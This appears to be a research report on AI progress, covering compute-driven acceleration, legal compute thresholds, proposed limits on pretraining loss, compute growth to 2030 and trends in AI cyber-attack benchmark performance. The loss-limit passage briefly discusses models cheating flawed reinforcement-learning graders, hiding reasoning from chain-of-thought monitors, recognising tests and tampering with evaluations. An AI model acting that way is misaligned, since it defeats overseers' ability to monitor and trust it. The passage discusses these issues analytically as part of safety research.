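One of METR's findings was about training compute, which is only part of the compute a developer uses. The Indian Express summarized it too broadly, saying that more compute was not the driver. Tadepalli objects that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

In Tadepalli's model of software progress, the exponent is 0.55 for research labor and 0.45 for research compute. Labor means effective labor, which rises when AI makes each researcher more productive. The table shows how different increases in the two inputs would change the rate of progress.

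| Increase in effective labor | Increase in research compute | Resulting rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | none | 1.9× |
| none | 4.2× | 1.9× |
| 1.9× | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| 2.8× | none | 1.8× |
| 12× | none | 3.9× |

The first three rows all match the acceleration METR measured, so the measurement alone can't show whether labor or compute was responsible. The fourth row uses an example from METR (2026) that starts from an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, their effective output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. With unchanged research compute, progress would then be 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the measured 1.9. The last row assumes the employees' own estimates were right, in which case the pace of progress would have almost quadrupled, well outside METR's interval.

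Anthropic's spending figures seem at first to support Tadepalli. The company spent 4.9 times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Raising 4.9 to the power of 0.45 gives 2.04, so compute alone could account for a doubling.

But Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about 3.9-fold a year during METR's baseline period, from 2023 to the first half of 2025, and METR's comparison treats progress in that period as steady. Improvements probably become harder to find, so a developer needs ever more compute to keep the same pace. Only growth beyond the earlier rate can then explain an acceleration. Spending grew 1.26 times as much as it would have at the old rate (4.9 / 3.9), and 1.26^0.45 is 1.11. By this calculation, extra research compute made progress 11% faster, which explains about a sixth of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale.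 That is consistent with METR's guess that AI accounts for 80%.

The result depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. The 3.9-fold figure is for all of Anthropic's compute, including what it used to serve customers. If research compute had been growing only 2.5-fold a year, the same calculation would attribute nearly half of the acceleration to it, and Tadepalli would be right. The spending figures also include internal use of Claude. When a researcher has Claude write code, the company pays for compute and gets labor, so the two explanations overlap.

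### Compute thresholds in law

Two prominent laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

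A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, while the model's capabilities become clear only later. Both thresholds still cover the largest known runs. The table applies them to published estimates and, for Opus 4, to an outside guess.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
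| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.3 × 10^25 (pretraining only) | yes | no |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10^24 | no | no |

Anthropic's models are a strong argument for the lower figure. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if any of its models exceeded that threshold, as its largest may well have done, but the company would not have to publish reports on new models below it. The disclosure doesn't include how many of these smaller models exceed 10^25 FLOP, though outside estimates suggest that the larger ones do.

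The lower threshold will also become less useful with time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. R1, a strong reasoning model when DeepSeek released it in January 2025, was already below both thresholds. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would bring in many models that are no longer near the frontier, and more small developers, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

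Neither law counts test-time compute, so a developer can make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, without bringing it closer to the threshold.

### The proposal to limit development by loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. He expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a wave of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep pace.

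A limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. If a developer achieved the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its model would still reach the limit. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute for this reason.

Kaplan's main objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. A loss limit of 0.88, for example, would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on AECI. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around such a limit. They could end pretraining early and move some of the text prediction into a later stage.

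Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. If the tasks or grading programs have flaws, a model can learn to cheat to get high scores. He points to automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better and Anthropic's larger models did better. Scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested, so these results are weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer.

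Kaplan partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring. A better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads its written reasoning can't see it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. But Kaplan thinks developers can still detect specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if they make the monitoring models stronger as the monitored models grow.

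Kaplan favors a combination of measures over a single limit on loss. Developers would test finished models with benchmarks such as the ECI, check directly whether the models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also permanently embed outside auditors in the company, and wait a while before using a new model internally to develop its successor. Most of these measures apply only once a model exists. The advantage of a loss limit is that developers can use much smaller models to forecast, before a large run begins, whether the run is likely to cross it.

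## How far training compute can grow by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4, the largest publicly known run. Evidence from 2026 suggests that enough chips and electricity could be available for such a run. It is less certain that developers will spend the money, or that they and governments will let training compute keep growing.

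### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* first extrapolated the growth in training compute, which was then about fourfold a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024, and at that growth rate a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It then estimated how large a run each physical constraint would allow, given planned expansions of supply.

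| Constraint | Largest run feasible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They expected power to become the limit first and chip production second. They did not try to predict whether companies would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

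So far, the largest training runs have stayed fairly close to the forecast trend. Fourfold growth a year from Llama 3.1 implies a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025 and 1.1 × 10^27 by December 2026. Grok 4 used three times the trend value when it came out in July 2025, but no publicly known run has exceeded it since, and the record is now about half the trend value. If an outside guess of 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos Preview is right, that model would be almost exactly on the trend.

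### Electric power and construction time

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power required 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

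Newer figures lead to a similar estimate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that capacity powered the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A nine-month training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in 8-bit format at 40% utilization, would need 10.7 million H100 equivalents, which would draw 12 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 efficiency. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, as it has in the past, the same run would draw about 4.5 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

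The largest AI data centers are now approaching one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt site would open in late 2028. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The largest AI data center today is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI. If its owner, SpaceXAI, used the whole site for a single nine-month training run on the same assumptions, it could perform 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 56 times the compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects two that are more than twice the size, QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Hyperion, with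 3.7 million H100 equivalents, could perform 7 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take three sites like Hyperion, or a single site built about a year later if the trend continues. The trend rests on only ten data points, and varying these within their margins of error mostly gave growth of 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year, around a central estimate of 3.3.

A data center takes about two years to go from the first visible construction work to one gigawatt of operating capacity. Epoch AI dates the start from satellite images or building permits, so this figure excludes some of the time developers spend finding a site and securing power. A nine-month training run that ends in December 2030 has to start by about April 2030. If its data center takes two years to build, construction must begin by early 2028.

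Connecting to the electricity grid can take longer than building a data center. In 2024, new transmission lines in the United States took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection. Companies can avoid some of this delay by building gas or solar plants next to their data centers, which takes less than two years. Epoch AI estimated that power for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

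The 2024 projection of power supply already looks too low. It showed AI data centers in the United States growing from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 gigawatts in 2030, which implies 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Some of that capacity is outside the United States, but the two companies together could have about as much as the projection implied for the whole country.

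### Training data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (2.5 × 10^13) × (5 × 10^14), or 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half the compute of the forecast run.

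Developers often use more tokens per parameter, which makes the text run out sooner. At 60 tokens per active parameter, the whole web would be enough for a training run of only 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, video and audio could perhaps triple the supply, and developers can train on the same text more than once. Accounting for both, and for differences in data quality, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The top of this range is 50 times the bottom, so data is one of the least certain limits.

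Reinforcement learning does not need more web text, so a developer could keep increasing training compute after the text runs out. But the essay *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that this training mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a shortage of text could limit capabilities even while training compute keeps growing.

### Communication within and between data centers

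After each batch of text, the chips must combine their results and update the parameters before they can start the next batch. Making batches larger helps little once they are already very large, so a large run needs many updates in sequence, each with some unavoidable delay. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, well above the limits set by the other constraints.

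A separate Epoch AI paper found that data movement could become a problem much sooner. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training*, runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the forecast run, become inefficient on current hardware because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers could still exceed this threshold by accepting lower utilization, and better connections between chips would raise it. If the largest run today is about 10^27 FLOP and runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will reach the threshold around the end of 2028.

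Linking distant data centers adds a modest further delay. Epoch AI calculated that a signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000-kilometer fiber-optic loop connecting sites across the United States, and that each update would require two trips. A 300-day run would then have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

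The links' bandwidth is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch, each update of a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, limiting a 300-day training run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to install many faster switches in parallel, which would raise the limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Such clusters are still uncommon in 2026. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which different sites can do separately.

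### The length of a run

Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that it makes little sense to train for more than about 8.6 months. A developer who wants to finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run lasting T years is proportional to

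T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic and hardware progress. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40 and T = 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

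The limit on run length is lower if algorithms improve faster. If they improve sixfold a year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best length for a training run is 5.7 months. The trend implies that the largest runs now last about 7.5 months, so developers may already have little reason to extend them. However, they can add new chips and adopt some new methods during a run, which makes long runs less wasteful than the formula suggests.

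Once run length stops growing, developers will need to increase the number or speed of their chips fivefold a year to sustain fivefold growth in compute. Until now, an increase of about 3.6-fold has been enough.

### Chip production and developers' share of it

In 2024, the main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data, and the packaging process that joins memory and processors. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors produced to rise by 30% to 100% a year. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each chip has become 1.35 to 1.7 times as fast per year, the number of chips has risen by about 50% to 85% a year, within the forecast range. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect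 a lull between chip generations.

Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 136 million a year later. It would then pass, during 2027, the roughly 100 million H100 equivalents that the 2024 analysis assumed the world would need before one developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

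However, training compute has been growing twice as fast as chip sales. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, and run length stays the same, that run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. The table shows how this share grows from two starting points, and how the first case changes if runs also become 1.4 times longer each year.

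| Years from now | Starting at 5%, constant length | Starting at 5%, length growing 1.4-fold | Starting at 1%, constant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 40% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 21% | 16% |

Longer training runs seem to solve most of the problem, but only if they can keep getting longer for four years. If run length stops growing in mid-2027, the share that starts at 5% still reaches about 68%.

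The starting point of 5% is probably too high, because it would mean that one run used about 2.6 million H100 equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has. In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the company's share of the world's operating AI chips at 10% to 15%. If the 7% still applied, OpenAI's final runs used just under 1% of the world's chips.

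Even a training run that starts with 1% of the world's chips would need 16% after four years, more than OpenAI has for all purposes. Developers can supply such a run by using less of their compute for experiments and users, or by obtaining a larger share of the world's chips. Otherwise, chip production has to speed up or training compute has to grow more slowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster. They still have room to expand, because the five best-resourced developers, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

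In May, Epoch AI calculated how long two companies might keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows. If they start with 20% of the world's chips and increase their chips fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will have 80% in just under five years. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the more recent rate, they will have 80% in three years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

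### Capital

Growth in chip supply depends on growth in spending. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, have been increasing capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computation as the year before. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the measured annual growth in new chip capacity.

Total capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The table shows how much companies would have to spend in 2030 to keep new capacity growing at different rates, assuming they spend $1 trillion in 2027.

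| Yearly growth in new chip capacity | Yearly growth in spending required | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | none | $1 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | $4.7 trillion |
| 4× | 2.7× | $19 trillion |
| 5× | 3.4× | $38 trillion |

Continuing the present 2.5-fold growth would take about 4% of today's world output by 2030, while fourfold growth would take about a sixth and fivefold growth about a third. Epoch AI concludes that once the top developers have used up the spare capacity, fourfold growth will be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. If spending stays flat, the stock of chips will still grow for years because companies will keep adding new ones.

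Investors have so far been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion pays for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Together, the chips and data centers cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a similar figure of up to $50 billion.

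Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the part Broadcom did not back. The difference is partly because the backed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limiting factor in the near term. That seems right for 2027, but this example does not show that lenders would provide several trillion dollars a year, or that suppliers could guarantee so much.

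An article by The Information says capital is already the main bottleneck in building data centers, and that the total investment needed by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep expanding.

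### Other forecasts and how they have done

Forecasters have used three main methods: extending past trends, modeling the supply of chips and power, and modeling how AI might speed up research and economic growth.

Extending past trends is a simple way to project growth, but the result depends on the period chosen. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost and power use doubled each year. If these trends continued, the leading supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The computing capacity of the largest data centers has since grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year.

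The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development published in April 2025, modeled supply and projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This implies 18 million at the end of 2025, and about 20 million had actually been sold by then, so the forecast has been accurate so far, if slightly low. The scenario's very fast progress comes mainly from AI systems taking over AI research, which the chip figures can't confirm.

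The economic model GATE implies that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this dubious, because investors don't know what returns to expect. It argues that they will instead expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see the returns from each before committing to the next.

Each increase in scale also takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A large data center takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. At its past growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but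 these delays would push that to about 2035.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The forecast, made in 2025, assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The forecast also cited an expected completion date of 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, but Epoch AI now expects 3.7 million H100 equivalents there by January 2028. The forecast could still prove right, because no company has yet tried to build at the scale where new chip factories become necessary.

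Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* sounds more optimistic. It argues that the growth in training compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use can feasibly continue until 2030, and likely will. The two forecasts differ mainly on investors. *AI in 2030* treats a change in investor sentiment as a reason the trends might break, while in the forecast about lead times, investors become more cautious as the sums grow.

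*Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from fivefold a year to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold. Better chips alone would provide 1.5-fold growth if spending stopped rising.

Governments also need to know how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in their laws. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

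These counts will be hard to check even when the dates arrive. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25, a figure inferred from its benchmark scores. If an estimate like this were four times too high, the model would be below the threshold and wrongly counted.

### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

If compute growth slows, algorithmic progress may slow with it, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on research compute and on how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

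From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's compute for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates. Researchers infer from this that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

In the paper's data, training compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, to 1.8-fold a year, time horizons would double every 14 months. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Reaching a working month, about 160 hours, would take roughly 6.5 more doublings, which is just under four years at the old rate and more than seven and a half at the slower one.

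For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because horizons at 80% are shorter and more of the growth needed to reach one month would happen after the slowdown.

The team also tested whether horizon rises steadily with compute, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family differ greatly in compute but little in methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how developers balanced model size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than the uncorrected fit predicts, so extra compute may help less at larger scales.

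The recent acceleration at Anthropic fits the rule less well, because METR attributes most of it to AI's contribution to research and none to faster growth in training compute. The main version of the model leaves out research labor. In an extended version that includes labor, the rule still holds if compute and labor slow together. But if AI does a growing share of the research, effective labor could keep growing while compute slows, and the delays would be shorter than forecast.

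### Deliberate slowing

Forecasts based on supply estimate how much compute developers could use if no one chose to limit it. Epoch AI considers tight regulation one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend. Developers could also agree to slow down, for example under the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit pretraining loss. Past trends in compute are a poor basis for estimating the probability of such decisions.

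The effect would depend on what the rules limited and for how long. If the compute used in training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a one-year pause that developers never made up for would leave them in 2030 with a fifth of the training compute they would otherwise have had. But chip production could continue during a pause in training. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after two years, so developers could catch up much of the way soon after the pause ended. The effects of a limit on chip production would last longer because factories take years to build.

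If training runs were capped in size, developers could still use their other chips for experiments. Algorithms could continue to improve, although more slowly if the largest gains appear only in large runs.

### An illustration for 2030

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10^27 FLOP, and it measures effective compute relative to that date. On the fast path, training compute grows fivefold in each of the next four years. On the slowing path, it grows fivefold, threefold, twofold and then 1.5-fold, or 45-fold in total. On the halted path, it does not grow.

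Each path has two versions. In one, algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year regardless of compute growth. In the other, improvement slows in proportion as compute growth slows, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

| Path | Training compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Effective compute, algorithms unaffected | Effective compute, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.3 × 10^29 | 8.1 × 10^32 | 8.1 × 10^32 |
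| Slowing | 4.5 × 10^28 | 5.8 × 10^31 | 3.1 × 10^30 |
| Halted | 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^27 |

The fast path ends with about three times the compute that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible by 2030. A nine-month training run using that much compute would need about 34 million H100 equivalents and, if energy efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, about 14 gigawatts of power. The world would have enough chips if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but the developer would probably have to link several sites.

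If compute stopped growing, estimates of further progress range from none to a 1,300-fold increase in effective compute. The lower figure is too pessimistic, because even in the model, algorithms would keep improving for a while, though at a falling rate. If efficiency doubled each year while compute stayed fixed, effective compute would reach 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 16 times its starting value. A cap on training runs alone might allow more progress than this, since developers could still increase their research compute.

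## How AI performance on cybersecurity tasks rises with compute

Since late 2024, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best AI models can complete on their own has doubled about every five months. This length depends heavily on how many tokens a model may use. With 20 times as many tokens, the best models of spring 2026 could complete tasks about seven times as long. Evaluators have measured this effect of test-time compute quite well, but they know much less about the effect of training compute because each new model differs from its predecessors in many ways besides the size of its training run.

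### Tasks timed on human experts

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for practice and competitions. Each challenge is a small, self-contained system with a weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, called the flag, which a program can check automatically.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has a suite of 96 of what it calls narrow cyber tasks. They include finding and exploiting software flaws, working out how a program functions without its source code, attacking web applications and breaking cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute uses 70 of these tasks to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little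 security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years of experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts with more than ten.

To calculate time horizons, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. A simple version of the curve is

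P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the time horizon at 50% success, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and s is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is 15 minutes. If s is 2 instead, the horizon at 80% success is 30 minutes.

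AISI mostly reports the horizon at 80% and normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite.

### The measured trends

AI models improved slowly on cybersecurity tasks at first. Their success rate on the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. These figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

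In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon at 50% success rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a precursor to that study, used five existing benchmarks and found that the horizon doubled about every five months.

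| Study | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | five years to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
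| METR's software tasks, for comparison | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

The recent rates agree fairly well, but the horizons do not. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of only 6 minutes. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, far less than the three hours Lyptus measured. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* reports that models in Peters (2025) had only a single attempt. Many of the human times also came from competitions and recorded how long the fastest team took, not a typical expert. Peters thinks this could be a major reason why the measured horizons were so short. If all the human times were too short by the same factor, the horizons would be too short as well, but the doubling time would still be right.

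AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months does not depend much on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings of people doing them. Each doubling also does not necessarily represent the same gain in ability, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks.

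### Models that outgrew the tests

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, far exceeded AISI's earlier trends. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not find the task length at which these models begin to fail, or measure how far they exceeded the earlier trends.

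Epoch AI avoided this problem by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a version of its capabilities index called the Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would predict (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, so the index is a weak measure of how well it can find unknown ones.

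AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time for separate tasks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models were outpacing tests built from isolated challenges. The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators now need more realistic tests with active defenders, although these are much more complex and expensive to build.

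AISI's latest evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI sees no evidence that this acceleration will slow.

### How test-time compute changes the results

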